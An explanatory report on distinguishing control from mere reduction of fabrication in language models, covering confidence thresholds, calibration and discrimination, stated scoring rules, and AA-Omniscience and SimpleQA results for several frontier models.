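# What counts as controlling, rather than only reducing, fabrication in language models

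## Reduction, control and how to tell them apart

In the study of language models, fabrication is specific, plausible content that a model presents as fact but that is false or has no support. Most researchers call this hallucination. A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict which words come next, and a chatbot built on one will often supply a date, a court case or a journal reference whether or not it has any basis for it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in the autumn.

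Developers have reduced the rate of fabrication a good deal since the early models, and most work on the problem reports its results as a lower rate. Control is a stricter requirement. The operator of a model is the person or organisation that deploys it and sets its instructions. An operator controls fabrication if they can set when the model asserts something, when it declines to answer and when it offers a guess marked as such, and the model then behaves as set. A company that runs a drug-information line wants the model to decline unless its confidence is very high, while a company that runs a quiz app may accept answers that are as likely to be wrong as right. If the developer has fixed the same mixture of assertions, refusals and guesses for both, neither company has control, however low the error rate is.

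Abstention is declining to answer, for instance with "I don't know". Speculation is giving an uncertain answer and marking it as uncertain. The same false sentence is a fabrication if the model states it flatly but speculation if the model presents it as a guess. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that an error with a suitable hedge should not count as a hallucination. They compare the hedge to a doctor's habit of separating a diagnosis from a hypothesis. Hedging every answer doesn't qualify, because the hedge then carries no information about any of them.

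### Why models fabricate

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) traces fabrication to both main stages of a model's development. In the first stage, pretraining, the model fits a probability distribution to its training text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this leads to fabrication even when the text contains no falsehoods.

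The proof turns writing into sorting. Take a pile of statements, half of them valid and half of them random plausible errors, and sort them with the model itself: call a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain cut-off, and invalid otherwise. If the sorting often goes wrong, the model must also write errors often:

error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

|V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cut-off and those statements' share of the training text. Pretraining tends to make δ small. |V|/|E| is also small for birthdays, since each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. So where a model cannot tell valid statements from erroneous ones, it will also make errors when it writes. Spelling causes few errors because it follows regular patterns,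 which make valid spellings easy to tell from erroneous ones. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one person's birthday from other people's.

This implies a rough lower bound on fabrication. In a stylised setting, a pretrained model should fabricate at least as often as the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should give false birthdays at least 20% of the time. The reasoning uses an estimator of Alan Turing's, in which the share of things seen exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the probability that the next thing will be new. If many facts appear only once in the training text, then many more are missing from it. Country capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong. The result extends Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023),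 whose model included neither questions nor the option of abstaining.

None of this makes fabrication inevitable in a finished product. A program that answers "I don't know" to everything never fabricates, and OpenAI's summary of the research, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), lists the inevitability of hallucination as a misconception. Training after pretraining could teach a model to abstain when it lacks the knowledge to answer. According to Kalai and colleagues, the obstacle is grading. Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A random guess at a birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point, so over 3,650 such questions a model that guesses would score about ten points while giving some 3,640 false answers. A model that always abstains would score zero.

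However unsure a model is, the best guess has a higher expected score than abstaining. An abstention scores zero, while at least one of the finite number of plausible answers has some chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten evaluations that feature on or make up well-known leaderboards and found only one, WildBench, that gives even minimal credit for admitting uncertainty. Developers choose data, methods and models by these scores, which pushes the finished model towards guessing.

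This argument about incentives doesn't establish how much fabrication would remain if the incentives were right. Yona and colleagues suspect that a lot would. They argue that most progress in factual question-answering has come from putting more facts into models, and that models may be unable to separate their true answers from their false ones. The two explanations are compatible, but they have different implications for an operator, because better incentives can make a model more likely to abstain without making it better at recognizing when it should.

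### When an answer is worth giving

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and an error costs L points. If the probability of being correct is p, the expected score of answering is

p − (1 − p) × L

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than L/(1 + L). Call that break-even point t, the confidence threshold. Turning the formula round gives the penalty that goes with any threshold an operator might want:

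L = t/(1 − t)

and with this penalty the expected score of answering comes to (p − t)/(1 − t). At t = 0.75 an error costs 3 points. A model that is 70% likely to be right can expect 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points from answering, so it should abstain. At 80% it can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2, so it should answer.

| Threshold t | Cost of an error | Expected score at 70% | Expected score at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
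| 0 | 0 | +0.7 | +0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −2.0 | −1.0 |

The row for t = 0 is ordinary accuracy grading, under which answering is always the better choice. (The 2025 preprint mistakenly lists a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75; the formula and the *Nature* version both give 3.) An equivalent scheme has no penalty and gives 1 point for a correct answer, t points for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. At t = 0.75, an answer must be more than 75% likely to be right to have a higher expected score than abstaining.

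The rule is much older than language models. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described it for pattern recognition, where a machine that sorts inputs into classes may refuse a doubtful one and leave it to a person. The machine should refuse whenever the probability of its best guess falls below a threshold, which depends on how bad an error is compared with a refusal. Raising the threshold reduces errors but also makes the machine refuse some inputs it would have classified correctly. The rule is guaranteed to be the best policy only if the probabilities are right, a condition that matters a great deal for language models.

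Earlier evaluations that penalised errors did so at the scoring stage, without telling the model. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the prompt, which they call an open rubric and the rest of this report calls a stated scoring rule. The version in the 2025 preprint begins "Answer only if you are > t confident" and then gives the points. One reason for stating the rule is that the harm from an error varies so much between uses. An invented expansion of an acronym does little harm, but an invented capacity limit for a lift could do a lot. If nobody states the penalty, no single model can be best for every use unless it is always right. Once the threshold is in the prompt, one model can in principle serve every use by answering exactly when its probability of being correct exceeds t. The preprint calls this behavioural calibration.

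Kalai and colleagues concede that ordinary users rarely type a confidence threshold, t. An operator can set t once, in the instructions that accompany every conversation, so it is a natural candidate for the setting an operator might use to control fabrication.

### Coverage, calibration and discrimination

Describing the performance of a model that can abstain takes more than one number. Coverage is the share of questions that it answers, and accuracy on answered questions is the share of those answers that are correct. A model that answers 60 questions out of 100 and gets 50 right has a coverage of 60% and an accuracy on answered questions of 83%, while its plain accuracy is 50%. Either figure is easy to raise alone, because a model could get 100% accuracy on answered questions by answering only the easiest one, and it gets full coverage by answering everything.

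To do well on both, a model needs a confidence signal, which is a number that reflects how likely each answer is to be right. The number might be a percentage in the model's response or a probability that an engineer reads from the model's internals. Such a signal can be good in two separate ways.

Calibration is agreement between confidence and the actual frequency of being right. Among all answers with confidence p, a fraction p should be correct, just as it should rain on 70% of the days for which a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. Discrimination is the signal's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. A signal can be perfectly calibrated and have no discrimination. Yona and colleagues give the simplest case, a model that is right 60% of the time and attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer. Its confidence is calibrated but useless to an operator, because the model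 answers everything with t at 0.5 and nothing with t at 0.75, and no setting removes the wrong answers while keeping the right ones. For the same reason, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) warn in *CALIBER*, a study of confidence in reasoning models, against relying on expected calibration error, the usual summary measure. It groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, so a model that reports its average accuracy every time can score very well on it.

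The standard measure of discrimination is AUROC. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes it as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1.0. In a simulation with 100,000 items in *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), a predictor that gave every answer the same confidence had perfect calibration but an AUROC at chance. Another predictor, which used only the difficulty of each question and ignored the answer, reached an AUROC of 0.83. An AUROC that high may therefore mean only that the signal tracks question difficulty, in which case two different answers to the same question would get the same score.

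A model can also discriminate perfectly but be badly calibrated. Suppose it gives 99% confidence to all its right answers and 97% to all its wrong ones. Every threshold up to 0.9 then lets every error through. This fault is easier to repair, because anyone with a set of graded answers can work out how often the model is right when it reports 97% and rescale its confidence to match. Rescaling can't fix the constant 0.6, because that score is the same for right and wrong answers.

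Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71. To bring its errors down to 5%, the model had to discard 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was still about 28%, and it became negligible only from about 0.95. They found that published AUROCs for realistic factual questions were mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. The losses are simulated and would change with the shape of the signal, but they explain why developers so often let their models answer, since at present levels of discrimination a stricter model would withhold many correct answers.

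In the theorems on pretraining, "calibration" refers to the probabilities that a model gives to pieces of text, which is why Kalai and Vempala could conclude that calibrated models must hallucinate. A model with well-calibrated confidence in its answers need not hallucinate, because it can abstain. Calibration error also doesn't measure fabrication. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that is always wrong and attaches 0% confidence to each answer has a calibration error of zero.

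### Five tests of control

A method gives an operator control over fabrication to the extent that it passes the following tests.

1. Response: when the operator changes the setting, behaviour moves the right way. A stricter threshold brings fewer answers and never more.
2. Target: accuracy on answered questions reaches the level that the operator requested.
3. Selection: the model withholds the answers that are wrong, and not just any answers.
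4. Robustness: the result survives new wording, new topics and new data.
5. Side effects: nothing else changes, and speculation stays available.

This list combines ideas from three papers, none of which contains all of it. A model shows what Kalai and colleagues call "controllable abstention" by performing well across a range of stated penalties. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets four training objectives: one model should adjust to any threshold without retraining, lose no accuracy at t = 0, fabricate less as t rises, and have an accuracy that matches the threshold in a precise sense given below. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) names three requirements for following a stated threshold: abstention must be an available reply, the model must apply the threshold to a probability of being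 correct, and it must have a usable estimate of that probability and use it.

A model that starts abstaining after an operator states a threshold may be responding to the mention of abstention rather than to the threshold's value. In that case, a threshold of 0.5 would produce as much abstention as 0.9. Moon therefore compares the model's behavior at different thresholds. If the model follows the threshold t and its beliefs about its answers stay fixed, coverage cannot rise as t rises, and a question it declines at 0.5 cannot get an answer at 0.9. Passing these checks doesn't prove that a model follows the threshold, but failing them is strong evidence that it doesn't. A high abstention rate at one setting is not evidence either way.

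Wu and colleagues set two conditions for the target test. More than a fraction t of the model's answers should be correct, and fewer than a fraction t of the questions it declines should be ones it would have got right. Without the second condition, a model could reach any target by answering almost nothing. But accuracy on answered questions is an average, so very safe answers can hide a batch of unsafe ones that the threshold should have stopped.

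A lower fabrication rate misleads most easily when a model answers only some of the questions. If a model that gets 70 questions right and 30 wrong declines half of them by coin toss, its errors fall from 30 to about 15. Somebody could report that as halving fabrication, although the model's answers are exactly as likely to be false as before. Yona and colleagues describe many claimed reductions as moves along an existing trade-off between errors and useful answers, and they want researchers to show more useful answers at the same error rate. Comparing methods at equal coverage serves a similar purpose.

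Robustness matters because of how these methods can fail, although none of the three definitions lists it separately. A model might learn to abstain in response to one particular phrase, or to hedge whenever a question contains a rare name, without using anything that deserves to be called its confidence. Moon's experiments therefore vary both the wording and the source of the questions, since an operator will write their own instructions and will not know users' questions in advance.

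The concern with side effects includes Wu and colleagues' requirement that accuracy not fall at t = 0, but it is broader. Yona and colleagues note that tuning a model to refuse obscure questions often makes it evasive about well-known facts, or less helpful with code and creative work. The ability to speculate is also easily lost. A researcher who asks for five hypotheses about an odd result wants low-confidence answers, labelled as such. A model that can no longer give any has become safer by becoming less useful, a reduction the operator did not ask for and cannot undo.

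### Two systems with the same error rate

An invented example with 100 questions shows the difference. System A gives 50 right answers, 10 wrong answers and 40 abstentions whatever threshold the operator sets. System B's counts change with the threshold. The last column gives the score under the rule above, which adds one point for each right answer and subtracts t/(1 − t) points for each wrong one.

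| Threshold t | System | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy on answered questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | A | 50 | 10 | 40 | 83% | +40 |
| 0.5 | B | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70% | +40 |
| 0.75 | A | 50 | 10 | 40 | 83% | +20 |
| 0.75 | B | 50 | 10 | 40 | 83% | +20 |
| 0.9 | A | 50 | 10 | 40 | 83% | −40 |
| 0.9 | B | 30 | 2 | 68 | 94% | +12 |

Systems A and B have the same error rate, coverage and score on a benchmark run at t = 0.75, so that run cannot distinguish them. At 0.9, B gives 32 answers and gets 30 right, which meets the target. A still gets only 83% of its answers right, and because each error now loses 9 points, it scores lower than a system that never answers. At 0.5 the scores happen to tie, because the 40 extra questions that B answers split into 20 right and 20 wrong, which is break-even at that threshold. Even so, only B lets its operator get 20 more correct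 answers by accepting 20 more errors.

If System A has the same knowledge as B and would also get 70 right by answering everything, it selects its answers well, because 60 answers picked at random would include 18 errors and A makes only 10. A therefore does reduce fabrication, but it offers no control. B selects well too, making 2 errors in 32 answers where a random 32 would include about 10. But to avoid 28 errors at its strictest setting, B also withholds 40 answers that would have been right.

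B also has a flaw that doesn't show in its overall accuracy. If the 32 questions it answers at 0.9 are among the 60 it answers at 0.75, then it got 20 of the other 28 right and 8 wrong. That is 71%, a little under the 0.75 threshold. If B had declined those 28 as well, it would have scored 24 instead of 20 at 0.75. A sample of 28 is far too small to prove that a real system misjudged its threshold, but the same pattern over thousands of questions would prove it, even if accuracy on all answered questions were comfortably above the target.

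## Fewer errors by answering less: SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience

In research on hallucination published in September 2025, OpenAI illustrated its argument with two of its own small models, o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-thinking-mini. Both had been tested on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with one right answer each. The first three rows of this table come from Kalai and colleagues, and the last row follows from them.

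| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Accuracy on answered questions | 46% | 24% |

GPT-5-thinking-mini makes about a third as many errors as o4-mini, but it declines half the questions. Errors fell by 49 percentage points while abstentions rose by 51. It also gets slightly fewer questions right, so there is no sign that it knows more. Someone could easily report the drop in errors as a two-thirds cut in fabrication without mentioning the rise in abstentions.

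Much of that fall could have come from declining questions at random. If o4-mini had answered only 48 in every 100 questions, chosen at random, it would have given about 12 right answers and 36 wrong ones, which accounts for 39 of the 49 points. The other 10 come from GPT-5-thinking-mini choosing better which questions to answer, or from differences in what the two models know.

GPT-5-thinking-mini may have chosen very well which questions to skip. If it would also get 24 right by answering everything, it gave up only 2 right answers to avoid 50 wrong ones. If it would get 35 right, it gave up 13 to avoid 39. OpenAI's comparison leaves out the model's forced accuracy (its accuracy when it has to answer every question), so nobody can tell how well it chooses which questions to answer.

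GPT-5-thinking-mini is still the better model for nearly any operator, since it scores higher whenever the penalty for an error exceeds about 0.04 points. But fewer than half of its answers are right, so it scores worse than a program that never answers once the operator's threshold passes 0.46.

### How AA-Omniscience counts errors

Scores for the current models come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI systems. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced its benchmark of factual recall, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the page for the current version, defines a hallucination rate:

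hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

The denominator leaves out every question the model got right, so the rate is the share of a model's failures in which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining or giving a partly correct one. People often misread it as the share of answers that are false. A model that gets 90 questions right and 9 wrong and declines 1 has a hallucination rate of 90%. Another that gets 10 right and 30 wrong and declines 60 has a rate of 33%, even though it gives more than three times as many false answers. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reported a case similar to the first, in which a Google model had a rate of 91% but still tested as the most accurate.

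Random abstention also improves the rate. A model that answers all 100 questions and gets 60 right and 40 wrong has a rate of 100%. If it declines half the questions at random, it will get about 30 right and 20 wrong, with 50 declined. The rate drops to 29%, although its accuracy on answered questions is still 60%. The denominator now includes about 30 questions that the model would have answered correctly, counted as if it had recognised that it didn't know the answers.

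This is why a very low rate means little without the accuracy. In the late summer of 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model by current standards, had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, at 1%. Kalai and colleagues observe that recognizing its limits may be easier for a small model. A model with no knowledge of Māori can decline a question in Māori, while a model with some knowledge has to estimate how confident to be in its answer.

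The benchmark's other headline figure is a net score, formerly called the Omniscience Index, which runs from −100 to 100. It is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and abstentions count as zero. This is the scoring rule for a confidence threshold of 0.5, which deducts one point for each error. Anyone who ranks models by the net score has therefore chosen that threshold, perhaps without meaning to.

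### The scores in late 2026

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the benchmark. It removed questions that had become too easy or were in the public set, added new ones and corrected ambiguous or wrong ones. The new version has 3,000 questions. The next table gives results per 100 questions for two versions of Google's Gemini 4 and two Claude models from Anthropic, drawn from the leaderboard and from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Some figures are calculated from the published accuracy, rate and net score, so rounding can shift them by about a point, or by several points in the last column.

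| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Accuracy on answered questions | Score at t = 0.5 | Score at t = 0.75 | Score at t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 4% | 96% | +46 | +42 | +29 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 11% | 93% | +54 | +44 | +16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 50% | 79% | +48 | +13 | −91 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 69% | 76% | +46 | +2 | −130 |

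Argon and Fable 5.1 have the same net score at a threshold of 0.5, but Fable 5.1 gives 20 more right answers and 20 more wrong ones per 100 questions. These differences cancel out at 0.5, while at 0.9 the extra errors put Fable 5.1 far below Argon. With no penalty for errors, Fable 5.1 would rank first of the four. Carbon would rank first at 0.5 and 0.75, and Argon would at 0.9.

So an operator can exert crude control by choosing a different model. This is a poor substitute for a setting, because switching models also changes the price, speed, style and knowledge, and the operator can choose only from the thresholds for answering that existing models have.

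The Fable 5.1 row also shows that a model's hallucination rate can rise when it answers more questions correctly and makes no new errors. The model leaves about 10 questions in 100 without a full answer. If it answered one of those correctly, its rate would rise from 22/32 to 22/31, or from 69% to 71%. Artificial Analysis now counts accuracy and the hallucination rate separately in its Intelligence Index, with weights of 10% and 5%. For a model in this position, the gain in accuracy and the rise in the hallucination rate would roughly cancel out in the index.

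OpenAI's current models guess more than Google's. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had a rate of 50%. On accuracy, GPT-6.2 Astra is second to Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's newest model. If its accuracy is about 70%, it gives about 18 false answers per 100 questions, against 5 for Gemini 4 Carbon.

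Strong models' hallucination rates differed just as widely in the middle of the year. The arrowtsx.dev blog post *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) collected Artificial Analysis's June figures: 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 86% for GPT-5.5, 48% for Claude Fable 5, 36% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 28% for GLM-5.2. Not all the rates have fallen since. The rate for OpenAI's flagship fell from 86% in June to 59% in November, but Opus's rose from 36% to 50% between versions 4.8 and 5.5, although the change of questions makes that comparison less reliable. Google's fell to 4% and then rose to 11% with Carbon, which also has more knowledge or abstains less often.

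In each case the developer changed the rate, and operators got whatever rate the next version had. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* that in November 2026 Google replaced Argon with a third version, Gemini 4 Neon, in the Gemini app. Anyone who had come to rely on Argon's caution there had to find out how cautious Neon was.

### Three reasons why errors fall

A model can make fewer errors because it knows more, because it has a higher threshold for answering, or because it is better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. More knowledge turns wrong answers into right ones without reducing how many questions the model answers. A higher threshold removes wrong answers along with some right ones. Better discrimination reduces the number of right answers lost for each error avoided, and it is the only one of the three that makes a threshold more useful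 at every setting.

The hallucination rate is fairly insensitive to knowledge, because questions that a model learns to answer correctly drop out of the denominator. A model that always answers has a rate of 100% whether it gets 10% or 90% of questions right (if no answer is partly right). A big fall in the rate therefore suggests that the model has a higher confidence threshold for answering or is better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The number of wrong answers per 100 questions also depends on how much the model knows.

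Yona and colleagues claim that most of the improvement up to early 2026 came from models knowing more. Their claim covers factual questions with clear answers, put to models that cannot search the web. They plot leading models' results on SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA, and find two groups. Most models rarely decline to answer and make many errors. The others make fewer errors but also give fewer right answers. No model gives many right answers and few wrong ones, as a model would if it knew a lot and could tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

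AA-Omniscience allows a rough check on later models. In the spring of 2026 Artificial Analysis had GPT-5.5 at 57% accuracy. With the 86% hallucination rate from June, that makes about 37 wrong answers per 100 questions. In September, on the old question set, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra an accuracy of 63% and a rate of 51%, or about 19 wrong answers. Had GPT-6 Astra kept guessing at the old rate of 86%, its better knowledge alone would have brought the errors down only to 32. So of the 18 points by which errors fell, knowledge accounts for about 5 and the greater readiness to abstain for about 13. (Doing the sum in the other order gives 3 and 15.)

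Google's Argon had an accuracy of 50% on the same question set, 5 points lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the previous model of its class. Artificial Analysis attributed part of Argon's overall gain to fewer hallucinations. These two improvements did not come mainly from greater knowledge.

That doesn't show whether models now require more confidence before answering or have become better at telling their correct answers from their wrong ones. Yona and colleagues' more important claim is about the ability to tell them apart, and it would still hold if all the 2026 gains came from requiring more confidence.

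### The discrimination gap

Yona and colleagues call models' limited ability to separate truths from errors the "discrimination gap", and they conjecture that developers may never close it completely. As part of their evidence, they cite published AUROCs for confidence signals on factual questions. A signal that measures how far a model's repeated answers differ in meaning averaged 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and tasks. Signals for GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions, and those for GPT-4o-mini reached only 0.68 to 0.72 on facts in biographies.

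Their simulation of a model that must cut its errors from 25% to 5% turns such figures into lost answers. (The percentages in the second column are theirs.)

| AUROC | Right answers discarded | Right answers left, out of 75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 52% | 36 |
| 0.85 | about 28% | 54 |
| 0.95 or more | under 5% | more than 71 |

Yona and colleagues conclude that a model should give doubtful answers with a hedge instead of withholding them.

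One reply is that models hold the correct information internally, but researchers haven't yet learned to extract it. This reply rests on work with probes, which are small classifiers that researchers train on a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) to predict whether a statement is true. Some of this work suggests that models hold more factual knowledge than their answers express. If so, an AUROC of 0.79 reflects the quality of today's methods, and a better probe could exceed it.

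Yona and colleagues accept that better probes might ease the trade-off, but they doubt that one internal marker of truth covers the whole long tail of obscure facts. Probes have generalised poorly, and models produce some falsehoods with high internal confidence, so the signal does not reveal the error. They also cite an experiment in which models trained to confess misbehaviour learned to admit deliberate violations of safety rules, but did not learn to admit fabrications. They infer that a model cannot report an error that it doesn't represent internally.

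The evidence counts against existing probes, but it is hard to see how any number of failures could rule out a better one. The confession result could also mean that training on one kind of admission did not teach the other. GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini are several generations old, and newer models may or may not do better than expected from the simulation.

Gemini 4 Carbon is the best test case, with about 58 right answers and 5 wrong ones per 100 questions. Its discrimination depends on its forced accuracy, which Artificial Analysis does not report, but we can work through some plausible values. The AUROC here uses only the decision to answer or not as the confidence signal, and counts partly right answers as withheld.

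| Carbon's forced accuracy, if it were | Right answers withheld | Wrong answers withheld | AUROC of the decision to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 of 60 | 35 of 40 | 0.93 |
| 68% | 10 of 68 | 27 of 32 | 0.85 |
| 75% | 17 of 75 | 20 of 25 | 0.79 |

The middle row assumes that Carbon knows as much as Fable 5.1, the most accurate model on the leaderboard at the time. The bottom row makes a pessimistic assumption about Carbon's selection, namely that Carbon knows a good deal more than any model had shown but withholds those answers. This row also matches the simulation's starting point of 25% errors. Carbon would then have cut its errors to about 7% of the answers it gives, while losing 23% of its right answers. The simulation gives roughly the same result for an AUROC of 0.85, the top of the published range, though for a slightly easier target. Carbon does better under the other two assumptions.

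This weakens the conjecture, at least in its practical form. Developers can now get errors down to a few in 100 questions without giving up half of the model's correct answers. But no model in the late-2026 table has both Fable 5.1's 68 right answers and Carbon's 5 wrong ones, so the combination of high accuracy and few errors that Yona and colleagues found missing is still missing, though models are now closer to it. It is also unclear what kind of discrimination Carbon has. On a benchmark with 42 topics, a model can avoid many errors by recognising which questions are obscure, but that may help much less for an operator whose users all ask obscure questions.

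Someone with access to Carbon could settle much of this with little effort by asking it the same questions twice and requiring an answer the second time.

### The leaderboard and the five tests

A leaderboard score fails the test of response because it records what a model did under one set of instructions, which cannot show how behaviour changes when an operator changes a setting. Carbon might become stricter on request, or it might give the same 63 answers under any instructions. The leaderboard does vary reasoning effort, but that isn't a threshold and it barely changes the net score. GPT-6 Astra got 44 at high effort and 43 at the two levels above.

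For the same reason, Argon had no target accuracy to meet. It was 96% accurate on the questions it answered, which would satisfy an operator who wanted 90%, but nobody requested 90%. An operator who would accept 70% has no evidence that Argon can provide the extra answers that 70% would allow.

The evidence on selection is better, and it is fairly good for the two Gemini 4 models. Both give far fewer wrong answers than they would if they abstained at random, on any reasonable guess about how accurate they would be if forced to answer every question.

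Robustness is more doubtful, because the same model, Argon, had a hallucination rate of 15% on the old questions and 4% on the new ones. GPT-6 Astra's rate hardly changed (51% and 50%). Flawed questions may explain some of Argon's difference, since a model that seldom guesses makes so few errors that a few faulty answer keys could account for most of them. Even so, an operator who had planned around either figure would have been wrong by a factor of nearly four on the other set. Memorised questions are a smaller concern, because across 86 models, net scores on the new version's public and private questions correlated at 0.991 and barely differed on average.

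AA-Omniscience can miss side effects of a stricter bar for answering. It tests factual recall and sorts replies into right, wrong, partly right and not attempted, with no category for a guess that the model marks as a guess. A model could therefore lose the ability to speculate without any change in its score. Artificial Analysis's many other benchmarks might show losses in other abilities, but comparing two different models on them cannot isolate the effect of a stricter bar, because the models also differ in other ways. Isolating that effect would require testing one model at several bars, which the test of response also requires.

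## Telling large models what a wrong answer costs

In 2026 three groups tested whether large models abstain more when the prompt states a higher penalty for errors, and their results seem to conflict. In one test, models abstained more as the penalty rose. In another, the abstention rate barely changed as the penalty rose to 100 points. In the third, the main model often declined to answer questions on which its confidence was far above the threshold it had been given.

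### Four frontier models on SimpleQA

In February 2026 Kalai and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The guide to the experiment's code, *Reproducing the experiments*, lists GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5, so it is unclear which they tested. They used default settings and did not try to equalise cost, so the results are a poor guide to which model is best.

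Each model first received the question alone, then with a scoring rule attached, for thresholds (t) of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. The rule gave credit for abstaining instead of penalising errors. Kalai and colleagues found the credit version easier to understand, and a small side test with penalties gave similar results. In their sample wording for the penalty version at t = 0.5, "correct answers receive 1 and incorrect answers receive −1", so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. In the sample for t = 0, only fully correct answers earn credit, and the model should make its best guess.

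The table gives results per 100 questions. The counts of wrong answers and abstentions are calculated from the published scores, so they may be off by about a point. All scores are on the penalty scale, where an abstention counts as zero.

| Model | Right, question alone | Wrong, question alone | Abstained, question alone | Right when told to guess | Score at t = 0.5, rule unstated | Score at t = 0.5, rule stated |
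|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 71 | +43 | +46 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 50 | +5 | +18 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 49 | +2 | +22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 46 | +7 | +14 |

Stating the rule improved every model's score at 0.5, and random abstention cannot explain the gains. GPT-5 and Grok 4 get about half the questions right when they answer everything. If they had declined questions at random, their right and wrong answers would have roughly cancelled out, leaving a score near zero. Their actual scores of +18 and +22 mean that most of the answers they withheld would have been wrong.

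The scores also imply a minimum abstention rate for each model, assuming it got no more questions right at t = 0.5 than when told to guess. Under that assumption, GPT-5 declined at least 18 questions in 100, Claude Opus 4.5 at least 22 and Grok 4 at least 24. Gemini 3 Pro may have declined as few as 4, which is reasonable for a model that is right 71% of the time and needs only a 50% chance of being right to justify answering.

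Abstention kept rising at the higher thresholds, with one exception. But at 0.75 and 0.9, none of the four models reached the accuracy the threshold required, and all scored below zero, so each would have scored higher by never answering.

Gemini 3 Pro's failure at the 0.75 threshold is surprising because it started at 71% accuracy and could have reached 75% by withholding only 6 of its 29 wrong answers while keeping all its right ones. Its score at 0.5 implies that at least about 74% of its answers there were already right, so raising the threshold to 0.75 can have added at most about one point to its accuracy on answered questions.

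Gemini 3 Pro's own responses contained enough evidence to meet the target, but the model did not use it when the prompt only stated the rule. Kalai and colleagues also tested a consistency check, in which the model answers twice and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, the first answer stands, and otherwise the reply becomes "I don't know". With no scoring rule in the prompt, the check cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from 28 to 9 per 100 and its right answers from 71 to 61. That is an accuracy of 87% on answered questions and a score of about +34 at t = 0.75. The check was less effective for the other three models, with accuracy on answered questions of about 75% for GPT-5, 71% for Grok 4 and 63% for Claude Opus 4.5.

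Kalai and colleagues designed the experiment mainly to study incentives for developers. Under ordinary accuracy grading, the check lowers Gemini 3 Pro's score by 10 points, so a developer who cares about the leaderboard would leave it out. When the prompt includes the rule, the check improves all four models' scores at every threshold. At t = 0, where abstaining is pointless, a different prompt is used to pick the better of the two answers, and Gemini 3 Pro's score rises from 71 to 73. The experiment is a good argument for changing benchmarks, but it is less useful to an operator, who has to work with a finished model.

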